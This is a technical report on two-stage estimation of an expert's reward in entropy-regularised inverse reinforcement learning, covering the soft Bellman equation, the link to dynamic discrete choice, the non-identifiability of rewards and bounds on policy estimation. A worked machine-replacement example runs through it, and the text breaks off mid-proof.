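# Two-stage estimators of an expert's reward in entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning

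## The problem and the model of the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The observed agent, which may be a taxi driver, a physician or the manager of a repair shop, is called the expert. The term implies only that the analyst treats the agent's choices as good by the agent's own standard.

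Each entry in the data records a state, the action the expert took in it, and the state that followed, but not the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists typical sources of such data, including workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and pilots flying helicopters.

A simpler use of the same log is to copy the expert. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the action from the state, and does not require the expert to be optimising anything. A good copy may be enough while conditions stay the same, but it can fail when they change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects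 of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences for owning and trading cars, and computed how people with those preferences would act under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on fuel, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Machine learning researchers estimate rewards for a similar reason. They often cannot write down the reward for a task, but they can learn one from demonstrations and use it to train a new agent in situations the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so how well a learned reward carries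 over to new conditions depends on which one the method selects.

### The decision process

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a finite set of actions, dynamics P, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, and these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state; π* denotes the expert's. The discounted return of a run is the sum

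R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

The worked example throughout this report is a machine that the expert can keep or replace. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculations are this report's own. The machine is either good or worn. If kept, a good machine becomes worn in the next period with probability 1/2, and a worn one stays worn. Replacement always yields a good machine. The expert replaces a good machine with probability 0.1 and a worn one with probability 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9.

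These figures determine how often each state occurs. The machine's state changes from good to worn with probability 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 per period, and from worn to good with probability 0.4. In the long run, changes in the two directions must be equally frequent, so 0.45 times the share of good periods equals 0.4 times the share of worn periods. The shares are therefore 8/17 for good and 9/17 for worn. Multiplying each share by the expert's action probabilities in that state gives the stationary distribution ρ*, the long-run frequency of each pair of state and action.

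| State | Action | Next state | Expert's probability | Long-run share of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | good or worn, 1/2 each | 0.9 | 0.424 |
| good | replace | good | 0.1 | 0.047 |
| worn | keep | worn | 0.6 | 0.318 |
| worn | replace | good | 0.4 | 0.212 |

A log of a thousand periods would thus contain only about 47 replacements of a good machine. The table does not include the reward. The unknowns are what a new machine costs the expert and how much worse a worn one is to run.

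### The entropy bonus and the softmax policy

An agent that maximises only the discounted return has, barring exact ties, a single best action in each state. Real experts do not behave like that. The classic example is in Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studies how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. If only mileage mattered, the optimal rule would be to replace an engine once it reached a threshold mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. One could add a random error to the optimal action, but Rust considered this inconsistent, because the agent would then solve an optimisation problem and depart from the solution at random, so the randomness has to be part of the problem that the agent solves.

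Entropy regularisation does this by paying the agent for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = − Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For the machine's owner it is 0.325 in the good state and 0.673 in the worn state, where the most that two actions allow is log 2 = 0.693. The expert maximises the expected value of

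Σₜ γᵗ [ R(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

The temperature λ > 0 sets the weight of the bonus. As λ falls to zero, the problem approaches the ordinary one without the bonus, and as λ grows without limit, the expert's policy approaches a uniformly random choice of actions.

The solution follows in a few steps, here in the notation of Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Let V*(s) be the largest value of this objective that the expert can reach from state s, and let

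Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′) | s,a]

be the value of taking action a now and continuing optimally from the next state s′. In any one state the expert then has only to choose a probability qₐ for each action:

V*(s) = max over q of { Σₐ qₐ Q*(s,a) + λ H(q) }.

This objective is strictly concave, so it has one maximiser. Setting the derivative with respect to qₐ to zero, with a multiplier η for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives

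Q*(s,a) − λ log qₐ − λ − η = 0.

The terms λ and η are the same for every action, so qₐ must be proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/λ). Dividing by the sum yields the softmax policy:

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/λ).

Putting this back into the objective gives the value of the state,

V*(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ),

and substituting that into the definition of Q* gives the soft Bellman equation:

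Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ λ log Σ_b exp(Q*(s′,b)/λ) | s,a ].

The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp, which exceeds the maximum by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The soft equation has exactly one bounded solution. Kang proves this by showing that a change in Q changes the log-sum-exp by no more than the largest change in any entry of Q. After discounting, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions therefore reduces the distance between them to at most γ times its previous value. A given reward therefore leads to one Q* and one policy.

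Taking the logarithm of the softmax policy produces the identity on which everything in two-stage estimation rests:

λ log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

An observer can estimate the left side from how often the expert takes action a in state s. The right side is the soft advantage, which is the value of that action minus the value of the state. With λ = 1, the machine owner's soft advantages are −0.105 for keeping a good machine and −2.303 for replacing it, and −0.511 for keeping a worn machine and −0.916 for replacing it. All four are negative because V* includes the bonus for mixing, which no single action receives. Subtracting one soft advantage from another in the same state cancels V* and leaves the difference in value between the two actions. Keeping is worth log 9 = 2.197 more than replacing when the machine is good, and log 1.5 = 0.405 more when it is worn.

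The temperature λ cannot be estimated from the log, because doubling R and λ together doubles Q* and leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets λ to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units, as is usual in both fields, and the machine example does the same. If the true temperature were 2, the same choices would imply differences in value twice as large.

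### The same probabilities from random utility

Econometricians reach the softmax policy without any taste for randomness. In their version, the dynamic discrete choice model, the agent maximises exactly, but part of what it maximises is invisible to the analyst. Each period the agent sees a shock ε(a) for every action and receives R(s,a) + ε(a) if it chooses a. A repair manager may know that a mechanic is off sick this week, or that an engine has begun to make an odd noise. The shocks are independent across actions and periods, and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. With scale λ and mean zero, the probability that a shock falls below x is

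exp(−exp(−x/λ − 0.577…)),

where 0.577… is Euler's constant.

The agent picks the action with the largest Q*(s,a) + ε(a). The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is also a Gumbel variable. The distribution function of the maximum is the product of the individual distribution functions, so the exponents add, and their sum has the same form with a new location. The expected maximum is λ log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ), which is the soft value V*(s) from before, and the softmax formula gives the probability that the agent picks action a. Because the expected future value is the same, Q* satisfies the same soft Bellman equation, and the two models coincide.

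For a worn machine, the value of keeping exceeds the value of replacing by 0.405 before the shocks are added. The owner therefore replaces the machine when the shock to replacing exceeds the shock to keeping by more than 0.405. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of scale 1 has a logistic distribution, so the probability of replacement is 1/(1 + e^0.405) = 0.4, as expected.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the model with shocks, which is the average shock to the chosen action. This is the average benefit the agent gets from acting on information that the analyst lacks. Among the periods in which the agent chooses action a, the shock to that action averages −λ log π*(a|s). The average is larger for less likely actions because the agent tends to take them only when their shocks are large. For the worn machine, the averages are 0.511 when the owner keeps it and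 0.916 when the owner replaces it. Weighted by the choice probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, they come to 0.673, the entropy in that state.

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem for λ = 1 and mean-zero shocks, and concludes that the two models cannot be distinguished from a log of states, actions and next states. If the shocks have a nonzero mean m, Q* shifts everywhere by γm/(1 − γ) and the policy stays the same. For the machine, with shocks from a Gumbel distribution with location zero and mean 0.577, the shift is about 5.19. Anyone comparing values computed under the two conventions needs to know about this shift.

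Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy, and prefer the account with unobserved shocks. But that account assumes that the shocks are independent over time, which rules out a hidden fault that persists from one month to the next. Rust acknowledged that this was a strong assumption and tested it.

### How two fields arrived at the model

Rust described the task of the bus study as the "inverse" of the problem in the literature on optimal replacement, which starts from given costs and derives the best rule. The study used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. Its nested fixed point algorithm tries a set of cost parameters, solves the Bellman equation for them, computes the likelihood of the observed choices, and moves on to better parameters. One evaluation of the likelihood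 for a problem with 90 unknown values took about four minutes on the IBM personal computer Rust used, and a search needs many evaluations.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed how to avoid the repeated solutions. They proved that the map from differences in value to choice probabilities is invertible, and not only for Gumbel shocks. An analyst can therefore estimate the probabilities from observed frequencies and then recover the differences in value from them. With Gumbel shocks, the inversion is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, as in the machine example. They applied the method to couples' choices about contraception and sterilisation, where the number of possible histories made the older approach computationally impractical.

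An early treatment in machine learning was Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which derived three algorithms for extracting a reward from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced entropy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), for a different reason from the two above. They wanted to model the routes that 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers took over more than 100,000 miles. They chose the distribution over routes with the greatest entropy among the many that matched the drivers' average use of motorways, side streets and turns, on the principle that a model should not include preferences that the data do not require. The entropy reflects the modeller's caution, and the drivers need not like variety.

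The 2008 model is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes, as turning into a street does, and it relied on an approximation for random dynamics. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this restriction by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only the states revealed so far, since an agent cannot act on outcomes that have yet to happen. The solution is the soft Bellman equation over a finite horizon, a recursion that contains a log-sum-exp. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the policy as the exponential of soft Q minus soft V, which is the identity above with λ = 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) had already brought Hotz and Miller's approach from economics to a machine-learning audience.

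### Estimating the reward in two stages

The two-stage procedure is a direct use of the identity. Rearranging the definition of Q* and substituting for it gives

R(s,a) = λ log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γ E[V*(s′) | s,a].

The first stage, a form of behaviour cloning, estimates the expert's policy from the log, typically by maximum likelihood. The second stage replaces π* with the estimate π̂ and uses this form of the Bellman equation to compute a reward from the logarithm of π̂. One can instead search over candidate rewards, as Rust did, and solve the control problem again for each one. Belomestny and colleagues describe both approaches and use the two-stage one, estimating the policy by penalised likelihood and the reward by least squares.

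For replacing a worn machine, the equation is R = −0.916 + V*(worn) − 0.9 V*(good). The expert's choices determine the −0.916 but not the two values of V*, so the second stage needs another condition to determine those values.

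## Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Replacing V*(good) and V*(worn) with any two numbers gives a reward under which the machine owner's policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the general result for finitely many states and actions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and Belomestny and colleagues give a version for continuous states. Both results describe the compatible rewards, those under which the expert's policy is the optimal entropy-regularised policy.

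### The form of a compatible reward

Suppose that the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature, and that the expert takes every action with positive probability. The compatible rewards are then exactly the functions

R_f(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π*(a|s) − γ E[f(s′) | s,a],

one for each function f that assigns a number to every state.

For any compatible reward, the rearranged Bellman equation at the end of the last section is this formula with f = V*, which gives one half of the proof.

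For the other half, take any f and try the values

V(s) = f(s) and Q(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π*(a|s).

The definition of R_f gives Q(s,a) = R_f(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]. The log-sum-exp of Q is

λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = λ log [ exp(f(s)/λ) Σₐ π*(a|s) ] = f(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. Q therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for R_f. That equation has only one bounded solution, so Q is the optimal Q* for this reward and f is its soft value. The softmax policy is exp((Q(s,a) − f(s))/λ), which equals π*(a|s).

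The proof also shows that f(s) is the highest expected return the expert can get from state s under R_f, including the entropy bonus. Choosing a compatible reward therefore means choosing how much each state is worth to the expert. Different functions f give different rewards, because each reward has only one soft value function.

Different functions f can produce similar rewards, however. Belomestny and colleagues show that, under the expert's stationary distribution, the root-mean-square difference between two compatible rewards is at least 1 − γ times that between their functions f. This bound is exact when the functions differ by a constant. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 10 to f in every state adds only 1 to every reward.

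Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy's probabilities sum to one in each state, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves n of the reward's numbers free. For the machine, the owner's two replacement probabilities constrain four rewards, so two numbers remain free.

The part of R_f that contains f,

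f(s) − γ E[f(s′) | s,a],

is a shaping term. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such terms to a reward leaves the optimal policy of an ordinary decision process unchanged. As Cao and colleagues point out, shaping terms do not exhaust the possibilities there. If the expert never takes some action, its reward can also fall by any amount without changing the behaviour. An expert with an entropy bonus takes every action sometimes, and the probability of each action fixes its value relative to the others, so only the shaping terms remain.

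### Two rewards for the machine

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the formula gives the machine's four rewards in terms of f:

- R(good, keep) = 0.55 f(good) − 0.45 f(worn) − 0.105
- R(good, replace) = 0.1 f(good) − 2.303
- R(worn, keep) = 0.1 f(worn) − 0.511
- R(worn, replace) = f(worn) − 0.9 f(good) − 0.916

One analyst might assume that replacing earns zero in both states. The second equation then requires f(good) = 23.03, and the fourth requires f(worn) = 0.916 + 0.9 × 23.03 = 21.64. The other two equations give rewards of 2.82 for keeping a good machine and 1.65 for keeping a worn one.

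Another analyst might assume that keeping the machine earns zero in both states. The third equation then gives f(worn) = 5.11, and the first gives f(good) = 4.37. Replacing the machine therefore earns −1.87 when it is good and +0.26 when it is worn.

| Choice of f | f(good) | f(worn) | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
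| replacing earns zero | 23.03 | 21.64 | 2.82 | 0 | 1.65 | 0 |
| keeping earns zero | 4.37 | 5.11 | 0 | −1.87 | 0 | 0.26 |

All three rewards lead to the same policy, but they differ on which action has the higher immediate reward when the machine is worn. If replacing earns zero, keeping the worn machine earns 1.65 more than replacing it. If keeping earns zero, keeping the worn machine earns 0.26 less than replacing it. The owner still keeps it more often than not in the second case, because a worn machine has a higher value than a good one under that reward (5.11 against 4.37). An analyst who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the assumption that keeping earns zero, but that reason comes from knowledge about machines, not from the log.

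More data of the same kind would not identify the expert's reward, because every compatible reward gives each observed action the same probability and therefore gives the whole log the same likelihood. Maximising likelihood does not pick out a single reward unless the analyst adds a condition, such as a known reward for a reference action or a requirement that the reward have the smallest mean square.

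A known end date can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the owner will scrap the machine on a fixed date for a known sum, and the rewards do not change over time. The policy in the last period determines the rewards up to v(good) and v(worn), the values of being in each state in that period. One period earlier, the advantage of keeping a good machine contains the term 0.45 [v(worn) − v(good)], and everything else in it is known. The policies in the last two periods therefore determine v(worn) − v(good), and with it the reward up to a constant.

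Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. The expert must be able to reach every state from the starting state by the last decision, and different sequences of actions must split the time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. The analyst also needs records of many machines that reach the end date, whereas a single long log would otherwise be enough.

If the reward can change between periods, the ambiguity returns, with a separate function f for each period. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for finite horizons and very general state and action spaces. In that setting, the reward is also undetermined at states the expert reaches with probability zero.

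### The log-policy reward

The simplest choice is f = 0, which gives the log-policy reward, λ log π*(a|s). It requires no knowledge of the dynamics, so behaviour cloning alone can estimate it.

The log-policy reward gives every state a soft value of zero. In the worn state, for example, the owner's average reward is −0.673, which the entropy bonus offsets. Since every next state has the same value, an expert with this reward would act the same way even if it ignored the future. The immediate reward for an action therefore includes all of the action's long-run consequences. The reward of −2.30 for replacing a good machine combines the price of a new machine with the lost use of the old one, and neither can be recovered from it separately.

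Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods assume, without stating it, that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. For a far-sighted expert, this is correct only if the value function is constant.

### Comparing policies without choosing a reward

For one important purpose the choice of f makes no difference. Take any policy π, which need not be the expert's, and start it in state s₀. Along a run, the discounted shaping terms have the expected sum

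E{ [f(s₀) − γ f(s₁)] + γ [f(s₁) − γ f(s₂)] + γ² [f(s₂) − γ f(s₃)] + … }.

Each negative term cancels the positive term that follows it. After T steps, only f(s₀) − γᵀ E[f(s_T)] remains, and the second part vanishes as T grows if f is bounded. Writing V^π(s₀; R) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under reward R, without any entropy bonus, this gives

V^π(s₀; R_f) = V^π(s₀; λ log π*) + f(s₀).

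The shift f(s₀) depends on the starting state but not on the policy, so for any two policies π₁ and π₂, the difference V^π₁ − V^π₂ is the same under every compatible reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* both state this as a theorem. The result would also hold if the values included the entropy bonus, because a policy's expected bonus does not depend on the reward.

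We can compare two fixed rules for the machine when it starts out worn: never replace it, or replace it whenever it is worn.

| Choice of f | Never replace | Replace when worn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | −5.11 | −4.13 | 0.98 |
| replacing earns zero | 16.53 | 17.51 | 0.98 |
| keeping earns zero | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The levels range from −5.11 to 17.51, so the value of a single policy means little without a choice of f, but the gain from replacing worn machines is 0.98 for every f. An analyst who only wants to rank maintenance rules can use the log-policy reward without knowing the true reward.

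The same reasoning covers some changes in what the expert may do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* considers an agent who loses some actions and then chooses the best softmax policy over the rest. All compatible rewards predict the same new policy and the same change in value relative to the old one. For instance, if a new rule forbade the owner to replace good machines, the probability of replacing a worn machine would fall from 0.4 to about 0.375, which comes from solving the soft Bellman equation with the remaining actions. The probability would fall because a new machine would be worth slightly less to an owner who could not replace it while it was still good.

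The cancellation generally fails if the discount factor or dynamics differ from those that produced the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that an analyst needs the exact reward only to handle such changes or to answer questions about the reward itself, such as what a replacement costs.

### Estimating the whole set

An analyst can also report every compatible reward instead of choosing one. This is simple in principle for an expert with an entropy bonus, because the compatible rewards are those formed by adding any shaping term to the log-policy reward. Estimates of the policy and the dynamics are enough to describe this set.

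Most of the statistical work on such sets instead assumes an expert who maximises the discounted return without a bonus. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a formula that Metelli and other colleagues derived in 2021. In its discounted form, a reward explains such an expert exactly when

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a] − A(s,a) · 1{π*(a|s) = 0},

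for some function V and some non-negative function A. The indicator 1{·} equals one if the expert never takes action a in state s and zero otherwise, so A is a penalty on unused actions.

This set differs from the set of functions R_f because its formula uses only whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. The machine's owner takes both actions in both states, so the penalty disappears and only shaping terms are left. The owner therefore counts as indifferent between keeping and replacing, and the difference between replacing 10 per cent of good machines and 40 per cent of worn ones is ignored. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set, but with an entropy bonus it would make the owner choose each action half the time, so the observed policy rules it out.

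Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set by the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. They let the analyst query the dynamics and the expert in any state. For S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that reaching error ε with probability 1 − δ can require a number of queries of the order of

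H³ S A [ log(1/δ) + S ] / ε².

Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The main analysis takes the expert's policy as known, so the queries are used only to learn the dynamics. The extra S in the brackets appears because the guarantee covers every reward in the set, and hence every V. The analyst must therefore estimate the whole distribution of the next state, whereas a single reward would require only the average of one function.

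Additional assumptions about the reward can make estimation harder. Metelli and colleagues show that the full set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour changes only slightly when the estimated dynamics change slightly, but that this no longer holds if the reward is required to depend only on the state. In their example, an arbitrarily small error in one probability reverses which of two outcomes the expert must prefer, and the estimated set moves by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Requiring the same reward in every period, or a minimum gap between optimal and other actions, can cause similar jumps.

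Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, estimate the set from a fixed log of past episodes. They estimate the mapping, given by the formula above, from each pair (V, A) to a reward. This is stricter than matching two sets, because each estimated reward must be close to the true reward with the same V and A. To measure closeness, they compare the values of a chosen evaluation policy under the two rewards, averaged over the states it visits. In the worst case their method needs on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The coefficient C measures coverage. It is the average ratio of how often the evaluation policy reaches each state and action to how often the policy behind the log does. Their lower bound is on the order of H²SC min(S,A)/ε², so the dependence on S and C cannot improve when there are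 at least as many actions as states.

The method also subtracts a penalty from reward estimates based on few observations, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the corresponding true reward. Without the penalty, a planner looking for high rewards would favour rarely observed actions whose rewards happened to be overestimated. If the estimate is never too high and is accurate along a near-optimal policy, a policy that is nearly optimal for the estimate is also nearly optimal for the true reward. This guarantee holds for each pair (V, A) separately, and the analyst still has to decide which pair to use.

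In games, rewards can be ambiguous even when the game is played only once. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two players with opposed interests, each of whom plays a softmax response to the other's mixture of actions. The log-ratio of the probabilities of two of a player's actions reveals only the difference between the two actions' average payoffs, where the average is over the opponent's actions. If the players have m and n actions, this gives m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, or two equations for four payoffs when each player has two actions.

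Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a linear function of d unknown parameters. The parameters are unique exactly when the equations have rank d, which requires d ≤ m + n − 2. When the parameters are unique, Liao and colleagues estimate both players' mixtures and then solve for the parameters by least squares, a two-stage procedure like the one for a single expert. Otherwise, they construct a confidence set meant to contain all the parameters that fit. They extend the approach to games with several states, where they must also estimate the dynamics.

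A set is most useful when the analyst has some outside knowledge but not enough to choose one reward. For the worn machine, subtracting the fourth of the reward equations from the third shows that keeping pays

0.405 + 0.9 [f(good) − f(worn)]

more at once than replacing. Over the whole set this can be any number, positive or negative. But if the analyst is willing to assume that a good machine is worth at least as much to the owner as a worn one, keeping a worn machine must pay at least 0.405 more. That assumption excludes the reward under which keeping earns zero, and it settles the sign of the comparison without settling its size.

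Someone who needs a single reward, for example to train a new agent, still has to select one. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how a guarantee for the whole set relates to the accuracy of the reward that a particular rule selects from it.

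## First stage: estimating the expert's policy

Every compatible reward contains the term λ log π*(a|s), so an analyst needs to estimate the expert's policy whichever reward they choose. The estimate has to be accurate on a logarithmic scale, where errors in small probabilities matter most. Overestimating a probability by 0.01 raises its logarithm by 0.02 if the true value is 0.40, but by 2.4 if it is 0.001.

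### Counting and smoothing

With only a few states and actions, the analyst can count. Let N(s) be the number of periods the log spends in state s, and N(s,a) the number of those in which the expert took action a. The log-likelihood of the choices in state s is

Σₐ N(s,a) log π(a|s).

Maximising this over probabilities that sum to one gives π̂(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s), the observed frequency. If the machine was good in 20 periods and the owner replaced it in two of them, the estimated probability of replacing a good machine is 0.1.

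The same 20 periods contain no replacement with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. The estimated probability of replacement is then zero, so its logarithm and the log-policy reward for replacing a good machine are both minus infinity. A longer log makes this unlikely for the machine. But in a problem with thousands of states, the expert visits some states only a few times, and the log will almost certainly lack some of the actions available there.

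Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, avoid zeros by adding a penalty of log(1/π(a|s)) for every state and action to the negative log-likelihood. The penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It has the same effect as one extra observation of each action in each state, so with k actions the estimate becomes

π̂(a|s) = (N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + k).

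For 20 good periods without a replacement, this gives 1/22 = 0.045, whose logarithm is −3.09, compared with a true value of −2.30. Adding half an observation of each action instead of a whole one would give −3.74. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the analyst's choice of penalty when an action is missing from the data.

Another remedy is to set a floor α on the probability that the estimate gives to any action. The analyst can do this by raising probabilities below α to α and rescaling the rest, or by mixing the estimated policy with a uniformly random one.

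### Penalised maximum likelihood

Counting fails when the state is a continuous quantity such as mileage, because the log may never contain the same state twice. The analyst then chooses a class of candidate policies, for example all those that a certain neural network can represent, and picks the member that best fits the log. Belomestny and colleagues study the estimate π̂ that minimises

−(1/N) Σₙ log π(aₙ|sₙ) + pen(π)

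over the class, where N is the number of recorded periods and pen(π) ≥ 0 is a penalty, for instance on large network weights. The first part is the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took. Without the penalty, this is behaviour cloning in its most common form.

As the log grows, the average log loss of a fixed policy π approaches its expectation under the stationary distribution ρ*. Adding and subtracting log π* splits this expectation in two:

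E[−log π(a|s)] = E[log(π*(a|s)/π(a|s))] + E[−log π*(a|s)].

The first term on the right is the expected KL divergence from the expert's policy to π, written K(π) below. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π agrees with π* in the states the expert visits. The other term is the expert's average entropy, which does not depend on π, so minimising expected log loss means minimising K(π).

The machine owner's average entropy is 8/17 × 0.325 + 9/17 × 0.673 = 0.509, which is the lowest expected log loss any policy can achieve in predicting the owner's choices. Suppose an estimate has the right probabilities for a worn machine but gives replacement of a good one the smoothed probability of 1/22. Its expected log loss is 0.521, which exceeds the minimum by K = 0.012. If the estimate gave replacement of a good machine zero probability, K would be infinite.

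K weights each state by how often the expert visits it. A low value is therefore compatible with large errors in rarely visited states.

This stage is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than the name behaviour cloning suggests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares it with min-max methods, which choose the reward that minimises the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus, minus the average total reward of the demonstrations. If the reward has the form λ log π, the best achievable return is zero, so this difference is −λ times the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π. Minimising it over rewards of this form is therefore the same problem as maximum likelihood, even in a finite sample.

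### A bound on the policy error

Belomestny and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

K(π̂) ≤ C · [ Δ + B τ / N ],

where C is a numerical constant, τ is a mixing time and

- Δ = min over π in the class of { K(π) + pen(π) },
- B = [ D log((1 + ΛN/τ)/α) + log(√(2M)/δ) ] · [ log(1/α) + 2 ].

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the estimate with the policy that someone who already knew π* would pick from the class. Δ is the approximation error, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce if the class and penalty stay fixed. The rest of the bound is the estimation error from having to learn from N periods.

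The constants D and Λ bound the covering number of the class, which measures its size. For a given ε, the covering number is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class lies within ε of one of them, in every state and for every action. The theorem assumes that its logarithm is at most D log(Λ/ε). For the machine, a policy consists of two replacement probabilities. A grid with ten values for each probability contains 100 policies, and every policy lies within 0.05 of one of them. Ten times the precision requires 10,000 policies. The covering number therefore grows as 1/ε², so D = 2. More generally, D corresponds to the number of free parameters. For an unrestricted table with m states and k actions, D is of order mk.

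The mixing time τ accounts for dependence between consecutive periods, since a worn machine that the owner keeps is still worn in the next period. The theorem assumes that n steps after any starting state and action, the probability of every event is within (1/4)^⌊n/τ⌋ of its long-run value, where the brackets round n/τ down. One step after a replacement, the machine is certain to be good, while the long-run share of good periods is 8/17, a difference of 0.529. Each further step multiplies this difference by 1 − 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.15, so after two steps it is 0.079, and τ = 2 satisfies the condition. The bound depends on N/τ, which acts as the effective number of independent observations. M corrects for a log that starts away from the long-run distribution. It is 17/8 if the log starts with a good machine, and it has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm.

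The floor α also enters only through logarithms, so a low floor does little harm. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises log(1/α) from 3.0 to 9.2. A floor that is too high does more harm, because it excludes the expert's own policy. With a floor of 0.2, the best permitted estimate of the good machine's replacement probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and K stays at or above 0.017 no matter how long the log is.

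### Why the error falls as 1/N

Averages of N observations usually have errors of order 1/√N, so a bound of order 1/N needs an explanation. The proof starts from the fact that π̂ minimises the penalised loss. Let π̄ be the policy that attains the minimum in Δ, and let

g(s,a) = log(π̄(a|s)/π̂(a|s)).

The penalised loss of π̂ is no greater than that of π̄, which means that the average of g over the log is at most pen(π̄) − pen(π̂). The definition of K also gives K(π̂) = K(π̄) + E[g]. Combining the two and dropping −pen(π̂), which cannot be positive, yields the basic inequality:

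K(π̂) ≤ Δ + ( E[g] − average of g over the log ).

It remains to bound the gap between the expectation of g and its average. For a fixed function with variance v that stays within b of its mean, Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains bounds the gap, with probability 1 − δ, by a quantity of order

√( v τ log(1/δ) / N ) + b τ log(1/δ) / N.

The floor keeps b finite, because log-ratios of two policies in the class lie between −log(1/α) and log(1/α).

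The function g is not fixed, however, because it depends on π̂, which is estimated from the same logged data. Belomestny and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to every policy in a finite cover of the class and add up the probabilities of failure. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ), where M is the covering number, and D enters the bound through M. The logarithm has slope at most 1/α above the floor, so policies within αε of each other have log-probabilities within ε. If ε is at most τ/N, the error from rounding π̂ to a member of the cover is negligible.

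The improvement over 1/√N comes from the variance. If a policy π respects the floor, the mean square of log(π*/π) is at most log(1/α) + 2 times K(π), an inequality that will also carry the policy error over to the reward. The function g is the difference of two such log-ratios, one for π̂ and one for π̄, so

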